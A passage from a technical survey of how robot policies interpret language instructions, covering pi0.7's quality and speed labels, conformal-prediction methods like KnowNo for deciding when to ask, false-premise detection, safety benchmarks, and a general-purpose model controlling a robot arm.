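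Broad pretraining also doesn't protect a model from the effects of narrow fine-tuning. The real arm that succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the one that succeeded in 35 both started from the same general π0.5 model. A company that adapts a general robot to its own workbench with demonstrations recorded in one arrangement would be repeating the setup that led to only 3 successes.

The failure rates from LIBERO therefore shouldn't be applied to generalist robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also cautions that failures under changed conditions do not by themselves establish memorization. The argument about the loss does apply to these robots, because it holds for any dataset in which two rules always agree. In broad data such cases would be rarer and more specific, so the errors would be harder to notice. For example, a policy might find cups anywhere but always put them in the cupboard on the left.

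### The four questions when an object has moved

The user's instruction names an object, and the camera shows where the object is. Pretraining linked the name to the object's appearance, but the fine-tuning demonstrations also linked the instruction to the place where the object was during those demonstrations. As long as the object stays there, nobody can tell from the robot's behavior which link it is using.

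The simulator measures success by the final state of the scene. To find out why an attempt failed, Chen and colleagues needed people to label what the arm did, and Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed.

The demonstrations don't determine how the policy treats any distinction that never affected the correct action. In the Spatial suite, for example, the policy could ignore the word "bowl" in all ten tasks without making a mistake.

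## π0.7: instructions supplemented with quality labels and goal images

Recordings with the same instruction can differ in how well the robot did the task. In one recording of "fold the shirt", the robot may fold the shirt neatly within a minute, while in another it drops the shirt twice and leaves it crumpled. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, included information about such differences in the input to two later models. π∗0.6 (November 2025) receives a short phrase based on a reward. π0.7 (April 2026) receives several labels and, optionally, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

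### π∗0.6 and the phrase "Advantage: positive"

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, began with a policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and had it practice folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes on real robots. People labeled each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The reward has the same form for every task:

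r_t = 0 at the end of a success, −C at the end of a failure, and −1 at every other step

C is a large constant, so a quick success earns more than a slow one and a failure earns least of all.

This reward doesn't show which movements helped. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the value function V(o, ℓ), to predict the total reward still to come. In an attempt that is going to succeed, that is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of movement compares two predictions 50 steps apart:

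A_t = (r_t + … + r_(t+49)) + V(o_(t+50), ℓ) − V(o_t, ℓ)

Suppose the value function predicts that a fold will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

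When the advantage is above a threshold, training adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The expert's corrections always count as positive. The policy then learns to imitate all the attempts, good and bad:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t, ℓ, I_t)

I_t is the added text, which the researchers leave out 30% of the time during training. In SimpleVLA-RL, the reward directly made actions more or less likely. Here, the researchers use it to sort recorded movements into better and worse ones. At run time, the input includes "Advantage: positive" so that the policy produces the better kind.

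"Positive" is relative to other attempts at the same task, and the engineers decide how selective the label should be. During practice they usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to about 10%, because the policy already succeeded most of the time but was slow.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and at the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

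Another experiment shows how success labels can add to an instruction. The policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers counted a fold as successful only if the collar faced up, and after two rounds of practice the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, but the appendix also lists 658 episodes with human corrections for this experiment. In either case, the robot learned from people's judgments which way the collar should face. SIMA 2 used a learned reward model to make such judgments in new games, and Amin and colleagues list their reliance on human labeling as a limitation.

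### Why a task description was not enough

Earlier π models received little more than a short description of the task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) wanted to train π0.7 on far more varied recordings, including poor demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people doing chores, and π∗0.6's practice attempts. They argue that a policy trained on all of this with ordinary task descriptions would average the different strategies and perform poorly.

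A flow-matching policy doesn't have to average literally, but it still reproduces the mixture in its data:

π(a | o, ℓ) = Σ_m p(m | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, ℓ, m)

Here m is the manner in which someone did the task. Suppose 100 recordings of "fold the shirt" include 20 that are fast and neat, 50 that are slow and neat, and 30 that are botched. A policy that imitated these perfectly would botch 30% of its folds and do most of the others slowly. More recordings in the same proportions wouldn't help, because this policy already minimizes the training loss.

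Gato's developers discarded episodes that scored below 80% of the expert return. Ai and colleagues keep poor episodes and label the manner m in which the task was performed, so that the policy can learn π(a | o, ℓ, m) for each m and the prompt can specify which m to use. Poor episodes are worth keeping because they contain situations that seldom arise in good ones, such as a shirt slipping off the table, and the researchers credit them with making the robot more robust.

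### The parts of the prompt

The table shows what a prompt for peeling vegetables might contain.

| Part | Example | Where it comes from in training | What it is at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | a person's description | the user's request |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | a person's description of that segment | the output of a high-level policy, or a person's words |
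| Speed | 8000 | the length of the recording in steps | a fairly short length for that task |
| Quality | 5 | a person's score from 1 to 5 | always 5 |
| Mistake | false | a person's label for that segment | always false |
| Control mode | joint | the type of command in the recording | the engineers' choice for each task |
| Subgoal images | the gripper holding the peeler | later frames of the recording, or generated pictures | generated pictures, if any |

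The episode metadata consists of speed, quality and mistake labels. The speed label is the episode's duration, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, so a higher number means a slower attempt. Most of the robots take 50 steps per second, so 8,000 steps last 2 minutes and 40 seconds. At run time the engineers set the label to the 15th percentile of the recorded lengths for the task, so only 15% of the recordings are faster. The control mode determines whether the policy outputs joint angles or hand positions.

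Subgoal images supply details that a sentence leaves out. For example, a picture of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to grip it, which "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. At run time a world model, here a 14-billion-parameter image generator, produces these images from the current camera views, the subtask and the metadata. It makes new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

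The world model learned from web images and videos of people as well as robot recordings, so it can depict results that no robot in the data produced. It also helps interpret the instruction. If someone asks for "the fruit on the largest plate" and the picture shows the gripper on the wrong fruit, the policy receives a detailed but incorrect goal.

Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the policy can work without them. 25% of examples include subgoal images, and 30% of those omit the subtask. Training drops all the metadata from 15% of examples, and also drops each of the three metadata labels 5% of the time. If these omissions are independent, about 73% of examples contain all three labels (0.85 × 0.95³).

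Ai and colleagues use subgoal images sparingly because the policy learns much faster with them. Given an image of the near future, the policy only has to work out which movement leads there from the current image. If every training example had a subgoal image, the policy would presumably learn much less from the text.

The omissions also let π0.7 use guidance, applying a rule like SIMA's to the metadata instead of the instruction. This pushes its movements further toward whatever distinguishes fast, highly rated attempts from the rest. The researchers use it for dexterous tasks.

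### A reward judgment entered as text

"Quality: 5" resembles an instruction to do the job well, but the policy learned its meaning from scores that people gave to recordings. Bayes' rule shows how these scores affect behavior:

π(a | o, ℓ, q = 5) = π(a | o, ℓ) · p(q = 5 | a, o, ℓ) / p(q = 5 | o, ℓ)

The first factor is the ordinary mixture of recorded behavior. The fraction favors whatever the annotators tended to score highly.

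Suppose 40% of the recorded folds leave the collar up, and annotators rate half of these 5 for quality. The other 60% leave it down, and a tenth of these get a 5. Among the folds rated 5, the share with the collar up is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.06), or 77%, so a policy asked for quality 5 would leave the collar up about that often. If the annotators ignored collars, the share would stay at 40%.

The score therefore serves one function of a reward, which is to rank behavior so that the prompt can specify the best. The phrase in π∗0.6 serves the same function less directly, because it is derived from people's success labels through the value function. In both cases, someone has judged success before the user gives an instruction.

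Like Gato, though, π0.7 only imitates, so its training doesn't push it to find tricks that would fool the annotators. But some of the attempts it imitates come from π∗0.6, which practiced for a reward, so it could learn a trick that the annotators rated highly. Guidance also goes beyond imitation by exaggerating what the labels have in common. Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance in π∗0.6 could produce overly aggressive movements, and π0.7 uses only moderate guidance.

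Annotators scored quality and marked mistakes, which Ai and colleagues describe as coarse labeling, while speed was measured by timing. The engineers then decided that every task should run fast, at quality 5 and without mistakes. Those are sensible defaults, but a user who wants a full bowl of soup moved may prefer a slower robot, and could ask for a longer duration because speed has its own label. Quality has only one scale, so the user can't use it to ask for more care with the tablecloth and less with the arrangement of the spoons.

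### Requests that reverse a habit

The benchmark policies that ignored or misused their instructions had mostly been trained on a few narrow tasks. Ai and colleagues tested whether a broadly trained model can follow instructions that go against a common pattern in its training data.

In the recordings of clearing a table, trash goes into a trash bin and dishes go into a dish bin. The researchers asked the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash bin and five pieces of trash in the dish bin. In a second test, they asked it to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had only recorded the task from fridge to microwave.

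π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests, though the charts show the scores only as bars without numbers. On the microwave task it needed the subgoal images to succeed. The pictures helped because the world model could depict the plate in the fridge from the wording alone, even though the robot recordings showed the food leaving the fridge.

The table-clearing test is better evidence than the microwave test that π0.7 follows instructions. Each of its 12 points requires putting an object in the unusual bin, so a policy that sorted objects the usual way would score zero. In the microwave test, four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could earn 67% without moving the plate.

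In Hou and Zhao's tests, the fine-tuned π0.5 failed every time the instruction changed only the destination. The results for π0.7 suggest that this weakness isn't inherent in VLAs, but they don't show which change overcame it, because π0.7 differs from its predecessors in data and memory as well as prompt.

π0.7 also did better with unusual references, such as "the object I would use to eat soup". All the models could pick up a spoon when the instruction used the word, but π0.7 did much better than the earlier ones when it had to work out which object the phrase described. Subgoal images improved its results further. In four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from training, it followed sequences of three to six instructions more successfully than π0.5 and π0.6.

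### Teaching a task by talking the robot through it

Some requests involve too many unfamiliar steps for π0.7 to manage alone. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer and, after a few false starts, completed only part of the task.

π0.7 did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer with the left hand". The person chose the order of the steps and sometimes which hand to use, and the policy produced the movements. π0.5 and π0.6 did poorly with the same kind of help because they couldn't follow the steps reliably.

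The researchers then fine-tuned a high-level policy on the coaches' words to predict the next step from the camera images, the task and the steps so far. On five tasks, this policy directed π0.7 about as well as the live coaches had. Nobody had to steer the robot by hand to record new demonstrations.

This keeps more of the convenience of language than Gato did, since Gato needed 500 demonstrations for a new stacking order. But the short request still didn't give the robot enough detail to act on. Someone had to spell out one acceptable way to do the task, which the high-level policy then learned.

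### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The model had learned folding only from recordings of other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. For comparison, they recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had steered robots for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each operator made three attempts without practicing first.

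| | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

One of the human figures must be slightly off, because 80.6% of 30 attempts isn't a whole number. With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. π0.7 performed about as well as the operators did on their first tries, but they would probably have improved with practice.

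When folding shirts with the smaller robot, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits their position better. The instruction "fold the shirt" allows either grip. The policy had to reach the same goal with a different movement, so replaying a memorized one would have helped little.

### More data, with and without labels

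In the laundry study, Ai and colleagues tested whether the same instruction covers too many kinds of attempt. They ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then made four datasets from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. They trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with metadata and one without.

With metadata labels, the robot's performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Adding the poorer demonstrations without these labels could make the robot perform worse. The recordings were the same in both cases, so the labels account for the difference.

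On the tasks that π∗0.6 had practiced, π0.7 matched versions of π∗0.6 that were each fine-tuned for one task, and it completed more boxes and difficult laundry items per hour. It did worse when the researchers left out either the metadata or the recordings of earlier models at work, and successes per hour fell the most. π0.7 therefore learned from practice, much of it done by other models.

Another experiment tested the effect of the data's variety separately from its amount. The researchers trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations, the version without the most diverse data did substantially worse than both the other version and the full model.

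This is good evidence that varied tasks help a robot do new things, and it supports the optimistic view of diverse data, but it doesn't show which kind of variety mattered. The data might have helped by ruling out wrong readings of the instructions, or by teaching movements that the new tasks happened to need. The tests with mirrored scenes isolated the first effect much better, though on a far smaller scale.

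The distinction matters to anyone adapting such a model. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets companies upload recordings and fine-tune its latest models for their own robots. These customers therefore have to decide what to vary in their demonstrations.

### How new the new tasks are

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. On unseen tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, the rate is between 60% and 80%. But Ai and colleagues doubt that they can say for certain which tasks are unseen. The dataset is so large that a similar skill may appear under another label, or as an incidental part of some other task.

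The air fryer test shows how hard this is to establish. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of one of its robots pushing an air fryer's basket, along with some recordings from the public DROID dataset. It called them "quite different" from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes that description. In the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato.

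The clip weakens the claim that π0.7 assembled the task entirely from unrelated skills. But the clip can't fully explain the success, because π0.7 had the same training when it failed to finish the task without a coach. Coaching changed only the instructions, so π0.7 was evidently able to use them.

Ai and colleagues reply that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behavior is truly new. That is true for a user who wants a sweet potato cooked, but the difference matters more to someone trying to predict whether the next request will work. If the robot succeeded because the data contained a close match, its success with one appliance is weak evidence that it will succeed with another. A model that had learned how drawers and baskets work in general would be more likely to succeed with both.

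### The four questions for π0.7

The user supplies an instruction and can add step-by-step coaching. The system usually supplies the rest of the prompt. It fills in the metadata and may generate subgoal images.

The words get their meaning from web data, from the recordings, and from people's descriptions of tasks and subtasks. The annotators' scores determine what "Quality: 5" means. When the robot uses subgoal images, the world model also turns the instruction into an image of a particular arrangement of objects and grippers.

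People had already judged many of the recordings, and π∗0.6 had practiced for rewards based on such judgments, though training π0.7 doesn't itself involve a check for success. In the evaluation, the researchers used scoring rules for each task, some of which still require someone to judge, for example, whether the robot has produced a "reasonable" table setting.

The metadata can't capture preferences that the annotators ignored or disagreed about. A subgoal image has the opposite problem because it specifies everything in view, including details the user doesn't care about. If it shows the plate on the top shelf of the fridge, it doesn't show whether the middle shelf would be equally acceptable.

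## Robots given ambiguous, impossible or underspecified requests

A robot could connect every word to the right object and still not know what to do because the request is ambiguous. If someone asks for "the bowl" and there are two bowls on the counter, even a policy with perfect grounding would find that both fit the word equally well. This differs from the failures of the benchmark policies that ignored or misused a clear instruction, where the policy was at fault.

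### Four gaps in a request

| What is missing | Household request | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A clear referent | "Place the bowl in the microwave", with two bowls on the counter | a question, or a reason to prefer one bowl |
| A true premise | "Bring me the red mug on the kitchen table", when there is no red mug | a look around, then an explanation |
| A stated preference | "Hand me my favorite drink", with several drinks in view | the user, or a memory of earlier choices |
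| A stated constraint | "Put the kettle on the table", with a toddler nearby | knowledge of what could go wrong |

A request can leave out several details, and filling in one may make another clear. Suppose a user asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one of them metal. The user hasn't said which bowl they mean or that metal doesn't belong in a microwave, but anyone who knows not to microwave metal can infer that they mean the other bowl.

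In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models planning for a robot notice when it can't carry out a request as given, such as one for someone's favorite drink. They gave six models 6,069 such requests, each paired with a photograph. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or asked for clarification most often, 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which is built for robot planning, did so 16.5% of the time. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when the requested object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fit the description.

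The robotics planner held back on 60.3% of requests that depended on personal taste, but on only 1.9% of those that could refer to several objects. Perhaps the word "favorite" makes it clear that information is missing, while "the wooden block" seems complete unless the planner checks for other wooden blocks. More reasoning didn't help; GPT-5.4 Mini held back 14.2% of the time without reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting. Newer models may be more careful.

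### How KnowNo decides to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should act and when it should ask. A language model plans the next step, and a separate controller carries it out. The two bowls are their example, and KnowNo handles them as follows:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and the request, then writes four possible next steps, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
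2. The same model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter, A to E, becomes that option's score.
3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The letters matter because a language model tends to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones. Scoring a single letter removes that bias.

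The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a controlled error rate. It requires N calibration cases, for each of which someone has marked the correct option. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did:

κ_i = 1 − f(x_i, y_i)

Here x_i is the scene, request and list of options in case i, y_i is the correct option, and f is the model's score for it. The engineers choose an error rate ε that they can tolerate, sort the values of κ from low to high, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that value is q, the robot keeps the options

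C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }

Suppose there are nine calibration cases, and the model gave the correct options scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. For ε = 0.2, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is set by the eighth-smallest value of κ. That value is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, which gives a threshold of 0.35. In a new kitchen, the plastic bowl scores 0.52, the metal bowl 0.38, and the other three options share the remaining 0.10. Both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one to use. For ε = 0.3, the seventh-smallest value would set the threshold at 0.50. Only the plastic bowl would pass, and the robot would act without asking.

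The method guarantees that

P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε

where y is now the correct option in the new case. The reason is simple. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its κ is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a joint ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than the eighth old value, so the correct option survives at least 80% of the time.

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A poor model gives correct options low scores, which lowers the threshold and leaves the robot with more options to ask about. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 in their kitchen scenarios, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. For tasks with several steps, they score each calibration case by the step where the model is least confident, so that the guarantee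 covers the whole task.

### Someone has to know the intended answer first

KnowNo measures how well the model's guesses match answers that people have already marked as correct, but it can't determine what "the bowl" means to a user. Ren and colleagues used 400 marked cases per calibration set, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. They also simulated the users. In one experiment, the user liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts, and the language model was given only some of these preferences.

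Ren and colleagues imagine that a robot in a real home would collect calibration cases from its user, who would explain what they had meant. The guarantee would then apply to requests like those. It could fail if the robot moved to a family with other habits, because the new requests would not come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

The guarantee also holds only on average across requests. If one request in twenty involves a microwave, a robot with a tolerance of 15% could choose the wrong bowl for all of those requests and still stay within the limit. Even with a correct option available, the robot can finish the task only if the text describes every relevant object, the person answers truthfully, and the arm can carry out the person's choice.

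The results on real robots date from 2023. Simple Set, the comparison method, adds options in order of score until their total score passes a fixed threshold. The researchers tuned Simple Set to produce the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
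| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen chores, one step | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking questions was clearly helpful, and KnowNo needed fewer of them than Simple Set. But a robot that asks in 92% of trials would be exhausting to live with. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot would probably ask less often in an ordinary home.

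### Robots that ask in their own words

Later methods still use conformal prediction but improve its inputs. *Introspective Planning* gives the planner a collection of reasoning examples so that its uncertainty better matches the task's actual ambiguity. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model, though calibration still requires scenarios paired with correct plans. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction closer to the level of the robot's movements. Its system samples several possible actions, describes their predicted results in words, and has a vision-language model judge which actions suit the task.

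SIMA 2 can ask its user questions too, and *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds this ability into a policy for a real robot arm. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model processes the scene and first outputs a marker indicating whether the request is ambiguous. If it is, the arm waits while the model asks a question. Once the request is clear, the model outputs another marker that either starts the movement or signals a refusal, for example because the object is missing.

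To teach the model to ask clarifying questions, the researchers had a larger language model write 1,150 dialogues about pictures of the workspace. Each dialogue begins with a vague request, continues with one to three questions and answers, and ends with a precise instruction. In 11 tasks with 20 trials each, people gave requests such as "Put the fruit on the plate" when the robot could choose an apple, a peach or an orange. With the new policy, the robot identified the right object and finished the task 82.7% of the time. π0, which received a precise instruction from the start, succeeded 79.1% of the time.

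The vision-language model completely lost its ability to ask when Lin and colleagues also trained it on movements, another case of catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the model preserved the ability, but as with π0, the robot could not do the tasks when the researchers connected the frozen model directly to the movement network. Adding a small trained adapter between the two solved the problem, and success on the fruit tasks reached 93%.

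The dialogues also determine which differences a model learns to ask about. Their pictures show objects that differ only in some respects, such as two blocks of different colors. A model trained on them is therefore more likely to ask about color than about which way a mug's handle should point.

### Requests for things that aren't there

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to detect false premises in requests. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), adds two kinds of false request to simulated tasks. Some name a plausible object that isn't in the scene. If the user asks the robot to close the blue safe when there is a jar but no safe, the model should say that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. Other requests are absurd, such as one to open "the top elephant", and the model should report the problem and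 stop.

Across nine tasks, IVA caught all the plausible false requests and 95.6% of the absurd ones. The comparison model had trained only on valid requests and, unsurprisingly, caught none. IVA succeeded at 42.7% of valid requests and the comparison model at 38.7%, so there was no sign that detecting false requests made IVA worse at carrying out valid ones. The combined score can mislead, because IVA scored 50% on the jar-closing task by catching every false request, even though it never closed the jar.

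The model may also have learned a shortcut for catching these requests. Because each scene has a usual task, it could flag any noun other than the usual one without checking whether the object is present. Researchers could test for this by putting a real safe beside the jar and asking the robot to close the safe.

Policies without this training often try to act anyway. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on LIBERO instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described false locations or required something physically impossible. π0.5 completed the original task in 77.2% of these attempts, compared with 94.5% when the instruction was valid. OpenVLA's rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%. In its failed attempts at tasks it could otherwise do, its hand still made an average of 69% of its usual approach to the original object, so in many of them the robot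 apparently tried to do the task and failed, rather than holding back out of caution.

Hou and colleagues also put a warning before the instruction, telling the policy to check the premises and hold back if it found a conflict. With π0-FAST, the warning mostly hurt performance. It cut completion of the original task by 20.8 percentage points when the premises were false and by 38.8 points when they were true.

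It can be hard for a robot to confirm that an object is missing, because the object may be in the next room. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends navigation agents to look for targets that don't exist and requires them to explore before they report failure. Simply giving an agent a "not found" action can make it give up too early.

### Rewording and background talk

People may phrase even a complete and correct request in unfamiliar words or make it in the middle of a conversation. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) had people reword instructions for simulated robot tasks without changing their meaning, and separately added irrelevant sentences before or after the original instructions. The table shows success rates in percent. LLARP is a policy for a simulated household robot.

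| Policy and test | Original | Reworded by people | With a long random remark | With a remark about where something is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 77.5 | 58.2 | 18.9 | 25.5 |
| π0, LIBERO Goal | 91.5 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 55.6 |
| π0, LIBERO Object | 97.5 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| LLARP, household | 98.3 | 83.7 | 60.7 | 46.2 |

π0 looks much more robust in the Object suite, where it can do without the words. In the Goal suite, a remark about the weather and someone's mood can halve its success rate. After one such remark, π0 responded to "turn on the stove" by picking up a cup. When LLARP had to find a lid and also heard that there was an apple on the sofa, it went to the sofa.

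The researchers chose these remarks to be irrelevant, but in a home, "there's an apple on the sofa" might be what a robot needs to know when someone asks for fruit. A robot that relies on context has to recognize which parts of it matter. Moskalenko and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant remarks first, which helped mainly with random chatter and much less with remarks that resembled commands.

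### What the person is already doing

People often show what they want while they ask for it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from both. Inverse planning works backward from someone's actions to the goals that would make those actions sensible. CLIPS combines this with a language model's estimate of how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that goal. In simplified form:

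P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) · P(a | g) · P(u | a, g)

A robot can use what a person has done so far to work out what an ambiguous request means. Suppose someone says "pass me the bowl" in a kitchen with a soup bowl and a mixing bowl. Before watching them, the robot gives a probability of 0.7 to serving soup and 0.3 to baking. Then it sees them take out flour and eggs, which has a probability of 0.8 if they are baking and 0.02 if they are serving soup. They are equally likely to say "pass me the bowl" in both cases, so the probability of baking rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02), or 94%, and the robot can pass the mixing bowl without asking.

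Like *Masked IRL*, CLIPS combines words with behavior, but it uses what people do in the course of their own work, so nobody has to give the robot a demonstration. In a grid world with doors and keys and in a simulated home, CLIPS identified goals much more accurately than three alternatives: GPT-4V, a system that took instructions literally, and inference from actions alone. Its inferences also correlated strongly with those of human raters.

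The method needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. Both are much easier to write for a grid of doors and keys than for a family kitchen, where someone may take out the flour only to reach the rice behind it.

### Constraints that nobody mentions

A person who asks a robot to put the kettle on the table may not think to add that a toddler mustn't be able to reach it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognize such dangers. It also presents methods for writing robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language. A program can tailor a constitution to a particular environment and amend it to bring the model's answers closer to human judgments.

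The ASIMOV benchmark asks questions about pictures and written scenarios, some based on real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) measures how often a model's safety judgments match those of humans. Gemini Robotics-ER, which was trained on such questions, and the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash performed similarly. A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers rare injuries more fully and adds generated videos and questions about physical constraints. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the benchmark as part of a layered approach, in which the model also reasons about safety before acting and lower-level systems prevent collisions.

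A good score shows that a model can recognize a danger when asked about it. The kettle request doesn't ask about danger, so the planner has to check for it unprompted, and the VLA then has to act on the result. Constitutions are written in natural language, so they have gaps too. For example, a rule against leaving hot things near children doesn't specify a safe distance.

### When a question is worth asking

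A fair objection is that people leave details out because context and common sense supply them. Someone who asks for the bowl in the microwave doesn't expect to discuss whether it is metal. Xu and Wu's results partly support this, since π0.5 did almost as well when it had to work out a reference from the scene.

But models sometimes lack the common sense that this objection assumes. In *VagueBench* (2026), an agent correctly followed an instruction to wash a cabbage in the sink and put it on the counter. When the instruction left out the sink, which most people would infer, the agent used the faucet as the location instead. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and that clarifying questions brought the results closer to what users wanted. Its developers have not yet extended the system to real-world robots.

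Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. If the robot's best guess is right with probability p, a question is worth asking when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of a question

Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of guessing correctly what a person meant, and interrupting them to ask does 1 unit of harm. If bringing the wrong mug does 2 units of harm, guessing has an expected harm of 0.2, so the robot should just bring one. If putting metal in the microwave does 1,000 units of harm, guessing has an expected harm of 100, so the robot should ask. KnowNo doesn't make this distinction by itself, because it applies the same error tolerance to mugs and microwaves.

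A test can't show whether a robot asks needless questions if every request in it is ambiguous, impossible or underspecified. When Yeke and colleagues told Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 when to abstain, its abstention rate on a sample of their requests rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, but a robot that refused everything would score 100%. They also count picking one of several blocks as a failure, although some users would be happy with any of them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for asking when a question about a picture is ambiguous and for answering directly when it is clear. Robot training could also pair ambiguous requests with clear ones.

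A robot can probably interpret most household requests using common sense, and asking about all of them would soon annoy its owner. But it can't infer someone's favorite drink from common sense, so it has to ask once and remember the answer. Lin and colleagues plan to add a long-term memory for such preferences.

### The four questions for unclear requests

The user gives a short request and, if the robot asks a question, an answer. A system like CLIPS also uses the user's actions as evidence of what they want.

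In KnowNo, the language model proposes possible meanings of a request, and labeled calibration cases set how uncertain the robot must be before it asks a question. In Ask-to-Clarify, the written dialogues determine which requests count as ambiguous. For safety, the people whose judgments the benchmark uses decide which actions are acceptable.

Ren and colleagues compare the chosen step with the intended one and check whether the robot completed the task. Lin and colleagues require the robot to select the right object and finish the movement. ASIMOV measures agreement with people and involves no robot movement.

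A user's answer settles only what the robot asked about. Someone who replies "the plastic one" hasn't said how long to heat the food or whether to cover it, and KnowNo will ask about those details only if the language model includes them among its options.

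## GPT-6 Astra: a general-purpose language model controlling a robot arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a general-purpose model for work such as coding, browsing and office tasks. Within days, people found that it could also control a robot arm. It takes camera images and a request and outputs where the gripper should go next, although nobody has fine-tuned it on recordings of that arm.

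Trained policies often fail because the demonstrations they learned from tie an instruction to one movement or place. If Astra works out the movement from the request and the scene, its response to "pick up the bowl" depends on what it learned from general data about bowls and about what people want when they ask for things, rather than on where the bowl stood in someone's demonstrations.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

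OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" and adds that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason before it answers. The description doesn't mention robot recordings, but it doesn't rule them out. OpenAI also had a robotics team until November, when it moved the researchers to other teams, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). So the testers know only that they didn't train Astra for their own robots.

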